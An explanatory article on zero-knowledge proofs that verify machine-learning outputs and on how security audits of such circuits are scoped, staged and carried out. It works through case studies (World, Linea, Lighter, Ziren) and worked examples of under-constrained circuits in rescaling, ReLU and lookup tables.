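# Security audits of zero-knowledge circuits for machine-learning verification

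## What a cryptographic proof of a model's output is

Zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML) is a branch of applied cryptography that lets the operator of a machine-learning model attach a short proof to an output, showing that it came from a particular model. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or, if the operator prefers, about the input. In a security audit of a zkML system, outside specialists look for mistakes in the mathematics or code that would let someone create an acceptable proof for an output the model didn't produce.

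The technique exists because companies often keep their weights secret. If the weights were public, a customer could rerun the model and compare answers, as *zkComposer* (2026) points out. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a "Volkswagen scenario", in which a vendor tunes a model for safety, which somewhat reduces its performance, reports the good safety results, and then serves customers the untuned version. Customers see only the answers, and both versions give plausible ones.

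The documentation for EZKL, an open-source zkML toolkit, lists other uses. A medical researcher could prove a benchmark result on patient data that reviewers are not allowed to see. A hedge fund could prove to an investor that its secret trading model performs as reported. A portfolio manager whose model needs too much computation to run on a blockchain could run it on an ordinary computer, then send the blockchain a proof that triggers the trades.

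Proving a model's output is far slower than running the model. *zkComposer* reports a test of zkGPT, a proof system for language models, on a 192-core machine. Generating 64 tokens (word fragments) took 94.55 milliseconds, and proving them took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Proofs for larger models are possible but slow. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that one system takes 150 seconds per token on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, and that another takes under 15 minutes to prove a whole 2,048-token run of a 13-billion-parameter model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no zkML product at any of the four vendors it surveyed and reports that the cost for frontier models is orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable.

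### The statement

Stripped of its machinery, a typical zkML proof establishes one sentence:

*I know weights w matching commitment c such that model(w, x) = y.*

Here x is the input and y is the output. Both are public, and so is the commitment c, a short value computed from the weights, usually with a hash function. The weights stay private. The provider publishes c once. Finding a second set of weights with the same commitment is computationally infeasible, so two valid proofs with the same c refer to the same weights. This makes it possible to check that a model answering a question in June has the same weights as the one benchmarked in March. The word "model" refers to the architecture, meaning the sequence of operations, which the proof system fixes in advance.

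Other proofs keep different parts private. If the model is public and the input is secret, for example, the prover proves the statement "I know an input x on which this model gives y". None of these proofs shows whether the model is accurate or safe.

### From model file to accepted proof

The hedge fund starts with a trained neural network and exports it to ONNX, a standard file format that lists a model's operations. A compiler reads the file and converts the model's real-number weights into whole numbers, because the proof system can only do arithmetic on whole numbers. This step is called quantisation. The compiler then writes the model's computation as a long list of polynomial equations. Each equation is called a constraint, and the whole list is called an arithmetic circuit.

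A setup program uses the circuit to derive a proving key for the fund and a verifying key for the investor. The proving key is much larger. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, South and colleagues reported a proving key of 219 gigabytes and a verifying key of 4.2 kilobytes.

When market data arrive, the fund runs the model. A program called the witness generator records every value in the equations: the weights, the inputs, each intermediate sum and the output. Together these values are the witness. The prover program combines the witness with the proving key to produce a proof. The verifier program takes the verifying key, the public values and the proof, and returns 1 or 0. South and colleagues note that recording the witness takes very little computation, so a provider can send its answer at once and prove it later, or only when a customer objects.

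| Step | Who carries it out | What the investor relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Training and export | Fund | Nothing beyond the published commitment |
| Quantisation and compilation | Fund, with a toolmaker's compiler | The circuit expresses the intended model |
| Key setup | Fund or toolmaker | The verifying key belongs to that circuit, and no one can exploit secrets left over from the setup |
| Witness generation | Fund | Nothing |
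| Proving | Fund | Nothing |
| Verification | Investor, or a program on a blockchain | The verifier code is correct |
| Acting on the result | Investor's application | It checks the right proof against the right commitment and input |

The investor must not trust the fund, which can rewrite the prover or discard the official witness generator and enter any numbers it likes. A line of code that computes the correct value therefore gives no protection unless a constraint also forces that value. Developers used to ordinary programming find this hard to adjust to. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) stress in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey) that the prover assigns the values and the constraints have to rule out the wrong ones.

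### One neuron as equations

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the inputs are 4 and 5 and the weights are 3 and −2. EZKL handles such a sum with a running total, and each row of the calculation has to satisfy one constraint:

input × weight + previous total = new total

The first row is 4 × 3 + 0 = 12. The second is 5 × (−2) + 12 = 2.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 up to but not including some prime, with numbers outside that range wrapping round. Many real systems use primes of more than seventy digits, but this example uses 97. In that field −2 becomes 95, so the second row reads 5 × 95 + 12 = 487, and dividing by 97 leaves the expected remainder of 2. A fund that would prefer a total of 50 cannot write 50 into that row, because the equation would fail. If the developer had left out the second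 constraint, the circuit would be under-constrained, meaning that 50 or any other number would pass.

Some conditions have to be checked indirectly. To show that a value X is not zero, the prover supplies a second number H, and the circuit checks that X × H = 1. For X = 5 the prover can supply 39, since 5 × 39 = 195, which is 1 more than twice 97. For X = 0 no such number exists. The prover may find H by any method, because the circuit only checks the product and never calculates H itself.

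Neural networks also contain functions that are awkward to write as polynomials. The most common is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. EZKL puts the permitted pairs of input and output, such as (2, 2) and (−3, 0), into a fixed table, and the prover uses a lookup argument to show that its own pair appears there.

*Honey I SNARKED the GPT*, a 2023 post by Gănescu, Morton and EZKL's lead developer, explains that EZKL handles fractions by default by multiplying every number by a power of two and rounding. With a factor of 16 (2⁴), a weight of 0.75 becomes 12 and an input of 1.5 becomes 24. Their product is 288, which is the true answer, 1.125, multiplied by 256, so the factor has grown from 2⁴ to 2⁸. Another multiplication by a number at the original scale would raise it to 2¹². In a deep network the values soon outgrow the lookup tables, so EZKL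 periodically uses a lookup to divide them back down. In this example, 288 ÷ 16 = 18, which represents 1.125 at the original scale.

Rounding introduces errors. At this scale, 0.1 becomes 1.6, which rounds to 2, and 2 represents 0.125. The proof therefore concerns the quantised model, whose outputs can differ a little from the original's. South and colleagues put the difference at up to a few percent when the user trades accuracy for speed, and they recommend measuring it before generating any proofs.

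Gănescu and Morton's smallest test model, with four transformer layers and about 250,000 parameters, needed some 16 million of these equations, or constraints. That is too many to read one by one, so an auditor reads the code that generates them.

### Soundness, completeness and zero-knowledge

Cryptographers ask three properties of such a system.

Soundness means that a dishonest prover cannot get the verifier to accept a false statement, except with negligible probability. The probability is not zero because the verifier tests the proof at random points, and a dishonest prover could get lucky. A statement that begins "I know weights" needs a slightly stronger property called knowledge soundness, which requires that the prover know suitable weights, not merely that they exist.

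Completeness means that the verifier always accepts an honest prover's proof of a true statement. Zero-knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the private part of the witness.

Constraints that are too weak break soundness, while overly strict ones break completeness. Honest users complain about completeness failures because their proofs do not go through, but soundness failures give no visible sign. Of the 141 vulnerabilities that Chaliasos and colleagues collected from audit reports, disclosures and bug trackers, 124 broke soundness, 14 broke completeness and 3 broke zero-knowledge.

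To exploit the neuron's missing constraint, the fund sets the total to 50 and carries that number through the rest of the network to the output it wants. The prover runs normally and the verifier correctly returns 1, because the values satisfy every equation in the circuit, but the circuit does not match the model. Nobody can identify such forgeries later by examining old proofs, because a proof does not contain the witness and zero-knowledge guarantees that nobody can extract the private values from it. EZKL's *Security* page places such a flaw in the proof construction rather than the machine-learning model, so testing the model more thoroughly would not find it.

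If the weights and input are both public, anyone who doubts an output can rerun the model to check it. Customers can't do this when the weights are secret, so they have only indirect signs of a problem, such as outputs that look implausible.

A circuit flaw can last for years, as one did in Zcash, a digital currency with private payments whose circuit does not run a model. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, a post on the Zcash community forum, reports that an under-constrained multiplication in the payment circuit would have let an attacker create counterfeit coins from May 2022 until an emergency fix on 1 June 2026. It is impossible to tell from the cryptography alone whether anyone did.

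### The main families of proof system

An auditor will mostly encounter three kinds of zkML system. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) distinguishes them by how much they tailor the proof to machine learning. Some compile the whole model into a general-purpose circuit, which is flexible but slow for large models. Others use protocols designed for particular operations, which are faster but harder to extend when architectures change. The ZKTorch system sits between the two. It breaks a model into basic blocks and proves each one with a protocol specific to that block.

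EZKL uses PLONK-style circuits, named after a 2019 proof system, and runs on a modified version of Halo2, a library that came out of Zcash. The circuit is a grid in which some columns hold fixed values, including the lookup tables, and others hold the witness. Switches called selectors determine which constraint applies to which row, and copy constraints force cells in different places to hold the same value. The prover treats each column as a polynomial and commits to it, and the verifier checks the required relations at a random point. Two different polynomials of limited degree agree at few points, so a false claim almost certainly fails this check. EZKL reduces ONNX's more than one hundred operations to about twenty, then builds those from running dot products, running sums and products, element-by-element arithmetic, and lookups. Its commitment scheme also needs public parameters generated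 from secret random numbers, and anyone who holds those numbers can forge proofs. EZKL takes its parameters from a public ceremony with many contributors, which is secure as long as at least one of them destroyed their share.

The second design, called GKR after its inventors Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, works through the model layer by layer. The prover begins with a claim about the output layer. As LambdaClass' *Interactive Proof Implementation in Rust* explains, a procedure called sum-check then reduces that claim to one about the layer before, and so on back to the input. Each reduction starts from a large sum, with one term for every combination of zeros and ones that a set of variables can take. The verifier replaces the variables with random numbers one at a time, checking in each round that the prover's answer is consistent, until it has a single value to check instead of the whole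 sum. Finally, the verifier checks the last claim against a commitment to the inputs and weights. The prover never has to commit to all the intermediate values, which saves much of the work.

Remainder is a system of this kind. In *Scaling Intelligence*, Arsenis, Cao and colleagues (2024) used it on a decision forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees. They proved the results of 128 trees on 128 inputs in under 54 seconds, about 180 times what it takes to run the forest. That version used a commitment scheme called Ligero. Worldcoin's *Quickstart*, the current documentation, describes Remainder as a GKR/Hyrax prover. In Hyrax, the prover runs GKR but sends commitments instead of bare values, so the exchange reveals nothing private. Lagrange's *DeepProve*, a commercial library for neural networks, also uses GKR. The company advertises proofs up to 1,000 times faster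 than competing systems.

The third design is the zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM. A developer writes the inference as an ordinary program, in Rust for example, rather than as a circuit, and compiles it for a simple processor. One fixed circuit then proves that the processor executed the program correctly. The witness is a step-by-step log of every instruction. *SoK* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security tools for zero-knowledge proofs, describes how the circuit splits this log among "chips", one for addition, another for memory and so on, and uses lookups to check that the pieces belong to a single run. Computationally heavy operations such as hashing often have their own circuits. Reusing one circuit for every program spares developers from writing constraints by hand, but the conversion from program to proof has many stages, and *SoK* counts each as a separate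 trust assumption.

In their basic form, these protocols need a verifier to send the prover fresh random numbers, called challenges. Practical systems avoid this interaction by using the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the prover computes each challenge by hashing the messages so far. If the hash omits anything it should cover, a dishonest prover may be able to steer the challenges.

### The layers an auditor can examine

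Chaliasos and colleagues sort the parts of a proof-based application into four layers: circuit, frontend, backend and integration. For zkML it helps to count the verifier separately from the rest of the backend, since it is the one piece of cryptographic code that runs on the customer's side. That gives five places where a mistake can turn a false output into an accepted proof:

- Circuit: the constraints, which should admit only the values that the intended computation produces.
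- Compiler: the software that translates the model file into constraints, including quantisation and the contents of the lookup tables. One mistake here can affect every model that passes through it.
- Proof system: the commitments, the sum-check or polynomial tests, the random challenges and the setup parameters.
- Verifier: the program that returns 1 or 0, together with the verifying key it uses.
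- Application: the code that supplies the public values and acts on the answer. Developers sometimes leave a check out of the circuit to save proving time and expect the application to perform it, and the guarantee then depends on the application doing so.

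## How an audit is scoped and staged

A circuit audit is a paid engagement of limited length. Before it starts, the client and the auditing firm agree which version of the code the auditors will read, which folders they will skip, what they may assume, and how many people will work on it for how long. Anyone relying on the report needs to know these terms as much as the findings, because the worst flaw may be in code the auditors didn't read.

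World (formerly Worldcoin), an identity project, has published two such audits of its circuits. Its camera, the Orb, photographs a person's irises, and software turns the photograph into an "iris code", a long string of numbers that World uses to recognise the same person again. World wanted to move its users to a newer version of the code without having their photographs on its servers. It chose a design in which the Orb sends the image to the user's phone, which computes the new code and uses Remainder, the GKR/Hyrax system described above, to prove that the code matches the image. World's server checks the proof without receiving the photograph.

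The *Mobile IrisCode Self-Custody Upgrade Security Audit Report* (2025) covers this system. Least Authority, a security firm in Berlin, wrote it for Tools for Humanity, the company behind World.

### Drawing the boundary

Developers keep changing their code, so they and the auditors first have to agree on which snapshot to review. Git, the version-control system most developers use, gives each snapshot (a "commit") a unique identifier. Least Authority reviewed the commit whose identifier begins with 7be737b and later checked the developers' fixes in the one that begins with 24ed455.

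The Remainder repository contains much more than World's circuit. The auditors started with the folder that holds the Hyrax prover and verifier, followed every function call that led out of it, and ignored any function that the Hyrax code never called. This took them to the World circuit and the code that compiles it, the sum-check code for the three kinds of layer the circuit uses, and the code that computes the Fiat–Shamir challenges. They also read a folder of shared data types. One of their two starting points was a test function that compiles the circuit and runs the proof, rather than the program that World's servers would run.

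The audit did not cover the code for Ligero, the commitment scheme in an earlier version of Remainder, so it gives no assurance to a company that builds on Remainder with Ligero. It also excluded a data-parallel option that the developers had only partly built and that World's circuit didn't use. Outside libraries were out of scope unless the report named them, although the auditors did run an automated check for libraries with known problems. The check flagged one unmaintained library, which the developers removed from the main code. The check still flagged it afterward because the Ligero folder used it, but Least Authority marked the issue as resolved since Ligero was out of scope.

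The largest exclusion was integration and deployment, meaning the phone app, the servers and how they call the audited library. The auditors therefore could not confirm or dismiss their concerns about how well the system protects iris images while processing them. They reported that the phone might leak an image through timing or through data left in memory, but said they had too little information to judge how feasible either attack was. They advised whoever integrates the library to investigate.

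### What the auditors took for granted

A circuit can check that an iris code matches an image, but not whether the image is a real photograph or numbers the user made up. World relies on the Orb for that. When the Orb takes the picture, it produces a commitment to the image, and the server compares a hash of that commitment with the one in the user's proof. Least Authority treated the Orb as trustworthy and did not examine it.

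The assumption affected how the auditors rated other problems. They found, for example, that the verifier didn't check the length of the user's commitment to the private inputs, which could let a cheat leave out part of the image. They rated the impact low for World, because the shortened commitment wouldn't match the Orb's, but critical for other uses of the same software. They also warned that the attack would become feasible if World made the iris code a private input, and World was already planning to hide that code from its servers. The developers added the missing check.

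Auditors can also make a new assumption when they check the repairs. In an audit by Least Authority, the verifier had originally accepted a proof for one eye twice, as if it covered both. The repair relied on signatures that the audited code didn't check, because the developers had left that to World's backend. Least Authority assumed that the backend would check them correctly and marked the problem as resolved.

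A threat model describes who might attack a system and what they can do. The World report has no section for one, so readers have to infer it from the findings, which involve a user who controls the phone and wants a false proof accepted, a server that might learn something private from an honest proof, and an attacker with local access to the phone. The report's list of "areas of concern" is generic. The corresponding list in the second World audit includes protection against prompt-engineering attacks, although the circuit takes no prompts.

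*Auditing Report for Ziren zkVM* (Ferles, Pailoor and colleagues, 2025) is more explicit about its scope. Ziren is a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) that proves the execution of programs written for the MIPS family of processors. The analysts, from the security firm Veridise, began with a list of questions, such as whether the circuits correctly encode the meaning of MIPS instructions. They then listed the files they would read by hand, the folders they would check with a verification tool, and the code they would test with random inputs. In a short chapter on trust, they state their assumptions, including that every component outside the scope is correct and that no outside code breaks anything the audited files depend on.

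### From first reading to final report

Least Authority describes the same working method in both World reports. The auditors look at the project's website, read the design documents and any earlier audits, meet the developers, install the software and think up possible attacks. When something in the code looks wrong, they write it up at once, before they know whether anyone could exploit it. They then try to confirm it by further reading, by experiment or with an automated test. The firm regards reading alone as the most tentative confirmation.

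The client receives an initial report and fixes what it can. The auditors then review the fixes in a new commit, mark each item as resolved, partially resolved or unresolved, and issue the final report. If critical problems are still open, the firm advises against publishing the report and recommends warning users. Published reports from this firm will therefore tend to show critical problems as already fixed.

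| Stage | First World audit | Second World audit |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 7 October to 29 November 2024 | 13 to 24 January 2025 |
| Initial report | 3 December 2024 | 28 January 2025, updated 5 February |
| Fix review | 2 January 2025 | 7 March 2025 |
| Final report | 2 January 2025 | 7 March 2025 |

Each schedule gives a single date for the fix review, which is also the date of the final report, so the schedules don't show how long the auditors spent reviewing the fixes.

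A fix review can also overturn a finding. Least Authority's *gnark Security Audit Report* (2024), which covers a library for building circuits, includes a finding that a function for adding polynomials seemed to compare only their degrees and constant terms, which could have produced wrong sums. During the fix review, eleven weeks after the initial report, the auditors realised that the function compared memory addresses instead, and they reclassified the finding as a non-issue.

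A "final" report is sometimes revised. Ferles and colleagues issued the first version of the Ziren report on 26 November 2025 and the sixth on 2 April 2026.

### The second World audit

World also has to prevent people from signing up twice, so it compares each new iris code with the existing ones. To avoid keeping the codes in one place, World has the phone split each code into three shares and send one to each of three servers. Any two shares can reconstruct the code, but one alone is not meant to reveal it. The servers compare codes through multi-party computation (MPC), which lets them calculate jointly on data that no single server can see. A dishonest user could send shares of something other than the real code, so a second circuit proves that the phone computed the shares correctly.

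Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025) covers that circuit. The same two researchers began this two-week audit eleven days after the first final report. They excluded the iris-code circuit because they had already reviewed it, and they examined the Hyrax prover and verifier only where the new code called them.

The auditors wrote that the verifier was difficult to review because critical functions were incomplete, as they had been in the first audit. The design called for three verifying servers, but the code contained one verifier, mixed in with the prover in a single test program. The auditors reviewed it as if there were three. They asked for another comprehensive audit once the developers had finished the verifier, separated it from the prover and integrated it into World's system. By the fix review, the developers had split the prover and verifier into separate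 programs. The request stayed in the final report, and neither of the two audits covered the integrated system.

The audit left other questions open because of limited time or scope. The auditors suspected that the method of encoding iris codes before splitting them might let a malicious server recover parts of a code by statistical analysis. They found no direct attack, but called their analysis preliminary and recommended a thorough one. They also couldn't tell whether World was free to change the encoding, because its construction was out of scope. World left the point unresolved, citing earlier design decisions and performance.

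### Splitting a large system

Some systems are too large for a single audit, or are still growing when the first one starts, so clients divide the work into several audits. The two best-documented examples are Linea and Lighter, neither of which runs machine-learning models.

The Linea network executes Ethereum transactions and proves the results with a zkEVM, a zkVM that mimics Ethereum's virtual machine. Its developer, Consensys, sent Least Authority a request for proposals on 8 March 2024 and an audit plan on 11 April. Phase 1 of the audit ran from 5 June to 1 July. Two cryptographers reviewed parts of gnark and its companion library, including the code for GKR, sum-check, polynomials and three elliptic curves. The report lists the scope folder by folder.

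Least Authority's *Linea zkEVM (crypto-beta-v1) Security Audit Report* (2024) describes the next review, which four people carried out from 8 July to 30 September. Its four parts covered the circuits that compress and combine proofs, the gnark frontend through which developers write constraints, the proof protocol, and the zkEVM itself. The auditors worked from seven commits across three repositories, so no single snapshot corresponds to the audited system. The review also overlapped with Phase 1, since the firm didn't check the gnark repairs until 19 September, less than two weeks before the zkEVM review ended.

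The exclusions were substantial and included an automatically generated file with all the constraints of one central module, including those that ensure individual instructions execute correctly. Other modules used data from that module, and the auditors wrote that they had to assume those data were properly constrained. They also assumed that some core arithmetic was correct and did not review the core of Vortex, Linea's commitment scheme.

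Another firm, zkSecurity, may have covered some of this. Its list of published work, *Audit Reports*, includes an audit of gnark's standard library from May 2024 and one of Linea's cryptographic and mathematical code from June, whose tags include Vortex. A reader would have to compare the folders and commits covered in each report to find out whether one firm examined what the other assumed.

Lighter is a cryptocurrency exchange that uses circuits to prove it has processed trades correctly. zkSecurity's *Audit of Lighter's zkLighter Circuits* (2024) was the first in a series. The developers later moved the circuits to a different proof library. zkSecurity's *Audit of Lighter's Block Circuits* (2025) was then the first of five engagements in four months, each with two consultants.

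| Start in 2025 | Length | Main subject | Notable exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | 3 weeks | Circuits that process blocks of transactions | All but one file of the large-number arithmetic |
| 8 September | 3 weeks | Changes since August, circuits that track account changes, large-number arithmetic | The wrapper, still unfinished |
| 6 October | 1 week | The wrapper, which ties the earlier proofs together | Code for one elliptic curve, and the outermost circuit |
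| 3 November | 1 week | Emergency withdrawals | The blockchain contract that pays out |
| 24 November | 2 weeks | Trading in several assets | None stated |

### Flaws between two engagements

Splitting an audit by component lets auditors start on the finished parts and gives each team a manageable amount to read, but it can leave the connections between components unexamined. The team reviewing one component has to make assumptions about the data that component receives from another. If it assumes the data are valid, while the other team assumes the receiving component checks them, the whole system can accept false statements even though each component is correct on its own.

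World, for example, requires each sign-up to include one proof that the iris code matches the image and another that the phone split the code correctly. The first audit covered the circuit for the first proof, and the second audit covered the other. In the second audit, Least Authority found that the verifier never checked whether both proofs referred to the same iris code. An attacker could use a real code in the first proof and random numbers in the second, then sign up again with new random numbers. This attack would have worked even if both circuits were correct. The auditors found it because they considered the two proofs together, even though one circuit was out of scope.

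Lighter had a similar problem. One part of the system publishes a hash that summarises all the account changes in a batch of transactions, and another part rebuilds that hash from the individual changes. The September engagement covered both parts, and the design overview in zkSecurity's *Audit of Lighter's Block and Delta Layers* (2025) includes a check that the two hashes match. The code for that check was in the wrapper, which the consultants had postponed reviewing. zkSecurity's *Audit of Lighter's Wrapper Circuits* (2025) reports that the code compared the hashes but ignored the result, so a prover could submit two that didn't match.

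An audit's scope can also include the code that calls a function but exclude the function itself. In August zkSecurity reviewed Lighter's risk calculations but only one file of the large-number arithmetic they rely on. In September it read the rest and found that the function for checking whether one number is less than or equal to another would accept 10 ≤ −10. The risk calculations used this function, so the circuit could have approved a change that made an account riskier. zkSecurity doesn't say whether the faulty version already existed in August, so the first audit's scope may not have hidden the flaw. Still, someone reading only the risk code would have seen a sensibly named function and had little reason to doubt it.

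Sometimes the out-of-scope code is a blockchain contract rather than another circuit. In its review of Lighter's emergency withdrawals, zkSecurity (2025) found that the circuit let users enter any number for the master account, which owns the account making the withdrawal. The severity depended on the contract that pays out the money, which was out of scope, so the consultants had to ask the developers how it worked. The developers explained that the contract credited the withdrawal to whichever master account was given in the proof. A user could therefore send the money to someone else's account by mistake. The developers changed the circuit to use an authenticated address.

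### How much work an audit takes

Audit firms report effort in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. Ferles and colleagues report effort most clearly, stating that three analysts spent five weeks on Ziren, or 15 person-weeks. Trail of Bits' *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025), the security firm's catalogue entry for its review of the EZKL toolkit, lists 11 weeks of effort but does not specify whether these are calendar weeks or person-weeks. EZKL received less effort than Ziren if they are person-weeks, but more if two people worked for 11 calendar weeks.

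Least Authority gives the audit dates and the reviewers' names but not the person-weeks spent. Multiplying the length of the audit by the number of reviewers gives an upper limit on person-weeks, since reviewers may have been working on other projects at the same time.

| Audit | Reviewers | Calendar time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, iris-code circuit | 2 | 8 weeks | At most 16 |
| World, MPC circuit | 2 | 2 weeks | At most 4 |
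| Linea, gnark | 2 | Just under 4 weeks | At most 8 |
| Linea, zkEVM | 4 | 12 weeks | At most 48 |
| Lighter, five audits in 2025 | 2 each | 10 weeks in total | At most 20 |
| Ziren | 3 | 5 weeks | 15 |
| EZKL | Not stated | Not stated | 11, if the entry means person-weeks |

A longer audit doesn't necessarily produce more findings. The two-week World audit reported nine issues and the eight-week one reported five, largely because the unfinished verifier in the second had so many gaps. A long list from a short review could also mean that there was more to find, which is one reason to take Least Authority's request for a follow-up seriously.

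### What the client has to supply

An auditor can read a set of constraints and work out what they enforce. To notice that one is missing, the auditor also needs to know what they were supposed to enforce, which the code doesn't show. Auditors therefore ask above all for a written specification, separate from the code, that states what the circuit should compute, which values are private, what range each value may take and which checks happen outside the circuit.

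Clients rarely have a single document ready that describes the whole protocol. For the first World audit, Least Authority received fifteen items, including academic papers, web pages of notes, a slide presentation and a blog post. The auditors found that these described most of the system well enough, but asked for one document covering all of it. World's lookup argument, for instance, followed a published protocol but omitted its final check, and the documents didn't explain why, so the auditors couldn't tell whether the omission was a mistake or a deliberate shortcut. The developers said the check was mathematically unnecessary, and after the initial report they wrote an analysis to justify leaving it out.

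A specification that disagrees with the code is also a problem. In the second audit, the documents gave the length of an iris code as 3,200, but the implementation used 4,096, the length after padding. The documents also described some values as private that the implementation made public. They defined the random numbers used to split the iris code as ordinary integers, when they should have belonged to a much smaller set of values. The circuit didn't restrict these numbers to the proper range either, which was one of the audit's critical findings.

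The other clients had similar problems with documentation. zkSecurity found that Lighter's documentation and whitepaper were out of date, and asked for a clear specification of which transactions may change which data. Least Authority called the documentation for Linea's zkEVM incomplete and scattered across many files and research papers, and the developers said they would improve it later. In its earlier gnark audit, Least Authority had asked for a proper specification of the GKR code because the paper it was based on contained inconsistencies and left out details. That request was also still open in the final report.

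Ziren's analysts had an advantage because the MIPS instruction set exists independently of Ziren and defines what each instruction should do. Ferles and colleagues still advised the developers, who had adapted Ziren from another zkVM, SP1, to write down every implicit assumption in the design. In zkML, the model file is a partial specification. It lists the operations but doesn't specify how the circuit should round, how large the intermediate values may become or which checks the developers have left to the verifier, so the client has to document those separately.

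Auditors also need developers who answer questions, and tests they can run and adapt. Ferles and colleagues used Ziren's existing tests to build their own, but noted that none of the existing ones checked whether a false proof would be accepted. Tests were out of scope in the zkEVM audit, but Least Authority found that the verifier would accept any claim that one list was a reordering of another, a flaw that a simple test could have caught.

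Finally, the code should be finished before the audit begins. zkSecurity (2025) reviewed Lighter's multi-asset trading circuits while the developers were still writing them. The consultants examined one commit in the first phase and a newer one in the second, which contained fixes for the problems they had just reported as well as more code to review. They recommended a period of stability before Lighter deployed the circuits, so that the developers could address all the findings and test the changes thoroughly.

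## Checking that the circuit forces the right computation

An auditor has to check that a circuit's constraints accept only what the specified computation produces. This means comparing the specification, the witness generator and the constraints. The constraints may accept values the witness generator would never produce, or the two may agree but both differ from the specification. Veridise's *ZK Circuit Equivalence Checking* describes a tool that compares the constraints with the witness generator, and notes that a match doesn't prove the circuit computes what its developer intended.

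### Loose circuits and wrong circuits

A circuit is nondeterministic if it accepts more than one output for the same input. The prover can then choose among them, as with the neuron whose total could be 2 or 50. Other circuits accept exactly one output, but the wrong one. Suppose the specification requires rounding 60.5 up to 61, but the circuit rounds it down to 60. The prover can then prove only 60, so an auditor who only looks for second solutions will miss the error.

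In *Certifying Zero-Knowledge Circuits with Refinement Types*, Liu, Kretz and colleagues (2023) found an error of this sort in the machine-learning library circomlib-ml, whose IsPositive circuit counted zero as positive. The error doesn't affect ReLU, which turns zero into zero either way, but it would matter in a classifier that should approve an application only if the score is above zero.

*ZKFUZZ* (Takahashi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that covers more than nondeterminism. The paper calls a circuit under-constrained if it accepts an input-output pair that the intended computation never produces, and over-constrained if it rejects any set of values that the computation does produce.

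The broader definition matters when a computation can stop with an error. In Circom, a language for writing circuits, an `assert` instruction can stop the witness generator but adds no constraint. Takahashi and colleagues found a money-transfer circuit that relied on an `assert` to check that the sender had enough money, and a dishonest prover could delete that line. The circuit allowed only one pair of new balances for each transfer, so a search for nondeterminism would have missed the flaw. Errors like this made up nearly half of the real-world bugs their tool found. An image classifier would have the same problem if its witness generator rejected pixel values above 255 but its constraints didn't.

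### Rescaling a product

Quantised inference needs a great many small divisions, and a finite field has no ordinary whole-number division. Suppose two numbers at a scale of 16 have the product 960, which represents 3.75 at a scale of 256. To get back to a scale of 16, the circuit has to divide by 16 and arrive at 60. The prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that

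960 = 16q + r

The correct values are q = 60 and r = 0, but the equation alone doesn't force them. If r can be anything, a prover can choose q = 7 and r = 848, because 16 × 7 + 848 = 960. The neuron's value then drops from 3.75 to about 0.44. Every other q also works with a suitable r, so the prover controls the neuron's value. To prevent this, the circuit needs a range check that keeps r between 0 and 15. The check can use a lookup argument with a table of the permitted numbers, as in *Certified but Private* (2026).

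Wraparound leaves a second gap. In a field with the prime 10,007 (the earlier example's 97 is too small to hold 960), a prover can choose q = 685 and r = 7. Then 16 × 685 + 7 = 10,967, which is 960 more than the prime and so equals 960 in the field. The remainder is within its range, but the quotient 685 represents about 42.8. Each of the sixteen permitted remainders has exactly one matching quotient, so the equation has sixteen solutions, fifteen of them false. With primes of more than seventy digits, the false quotients still exist but are enormous.

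The quotient q therefore needs a range check too. If q can't exceed 624, then 16q + r can't exceed 9,999, which is below the prime, so the sum can't wrap around. A limit of 1,023, which a programmer might choose because it fits in ten bits, would still allow q = 685.

Both mistakes have occurred in published libraries. Liu and colleagues found that the remainder circuit in circom-bigint, a library for large numbers, had no range check on the remainder. Takahashi and colleagues found a circuit for halving a number that checked that the remainder was 0 or 1 but didn't limit the quotient. In their example, which uses arithmetic modulo the prime 11, half of 7 should be 3 with remainder 1, but the circuit also accepts 9 with remainder 0, because 2 × 9 = 18, which equals 7 modulo 11.

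Negative numbers need further care, because the field stores −960 as 9,047. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical EZKL circuit that splits a number into a sign, +1 or −1, and digits in a large base (16,384 by default), with a range check on each digit. Zero has two representations in this scheme, since it can take either sign. By Takahashi and colleagues' definition, this is harmless as long as the choice of sign doesn't change the output. But if a later step approved applications whenever the sign was +1, the prover could decide the outcome for a score of exactly zero.

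### ReLU and activation tables

A circuit can encode ReLU by having the prover supply a switch b, which should be 1 for a positive input x and 0 for a negative one. The circuit checks that b × (1 − b) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy, and that the output y equals b × x. Neither equation connects b to the sign of x, so a prover can set b = 0 when x = 5 and output 0 instead of 5, or set b = 1 when x = −3 and output −3 instead of 0.

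The missing constraint is a range check on the size of x. The circuit can calculate m = (2b − 1) × x, which equals x when b is 1 and −x when b is 0, and require m to lie between 0 and 4,095. If the prover claims that 5 is negative, m becomes −5, which the field stores as 10,002, and the check fails.

This limit can also be too high. If the circuit allowed m to go up to 8,191, a prover could claim that 3,000 is negative. Then m would be 10,007 − 3,000 = 7,007, which is within the limit, and ReLU would turn 3,000 into 0. The limit has to be below half the prime so that a number and its negative can't both pass.

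Functions such as the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, don't have a simple formula in a finite field, so the circuit uses a table. If values are multiplied by 16 and rounded, an input of 2 becomes 32 and its sigmoid, about 0.88, becomes 14. An input of −2 becomes −32, and its sigmoid, about 0.12, becomes 2. The table contains the pairs (32, 14) and (−32, 2), and the circuit has to look up each input and output as a pair. If it checked separately that −32 appears in the input column and 14 in the output column, the prover could pass both checks and report 0.875 where the model gives 0.125.

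A circuit can enforce a lookup correctly but use a table whose scale doesn't match the input. If the developer forgets to rescale from 256 to 16 before the sigmoid, an input of 2 reaches the table as 512. At the table's scale of 16, 512 represents 32, so honest and dishonest provers both get the wrong output of 16, which represents 1.0.

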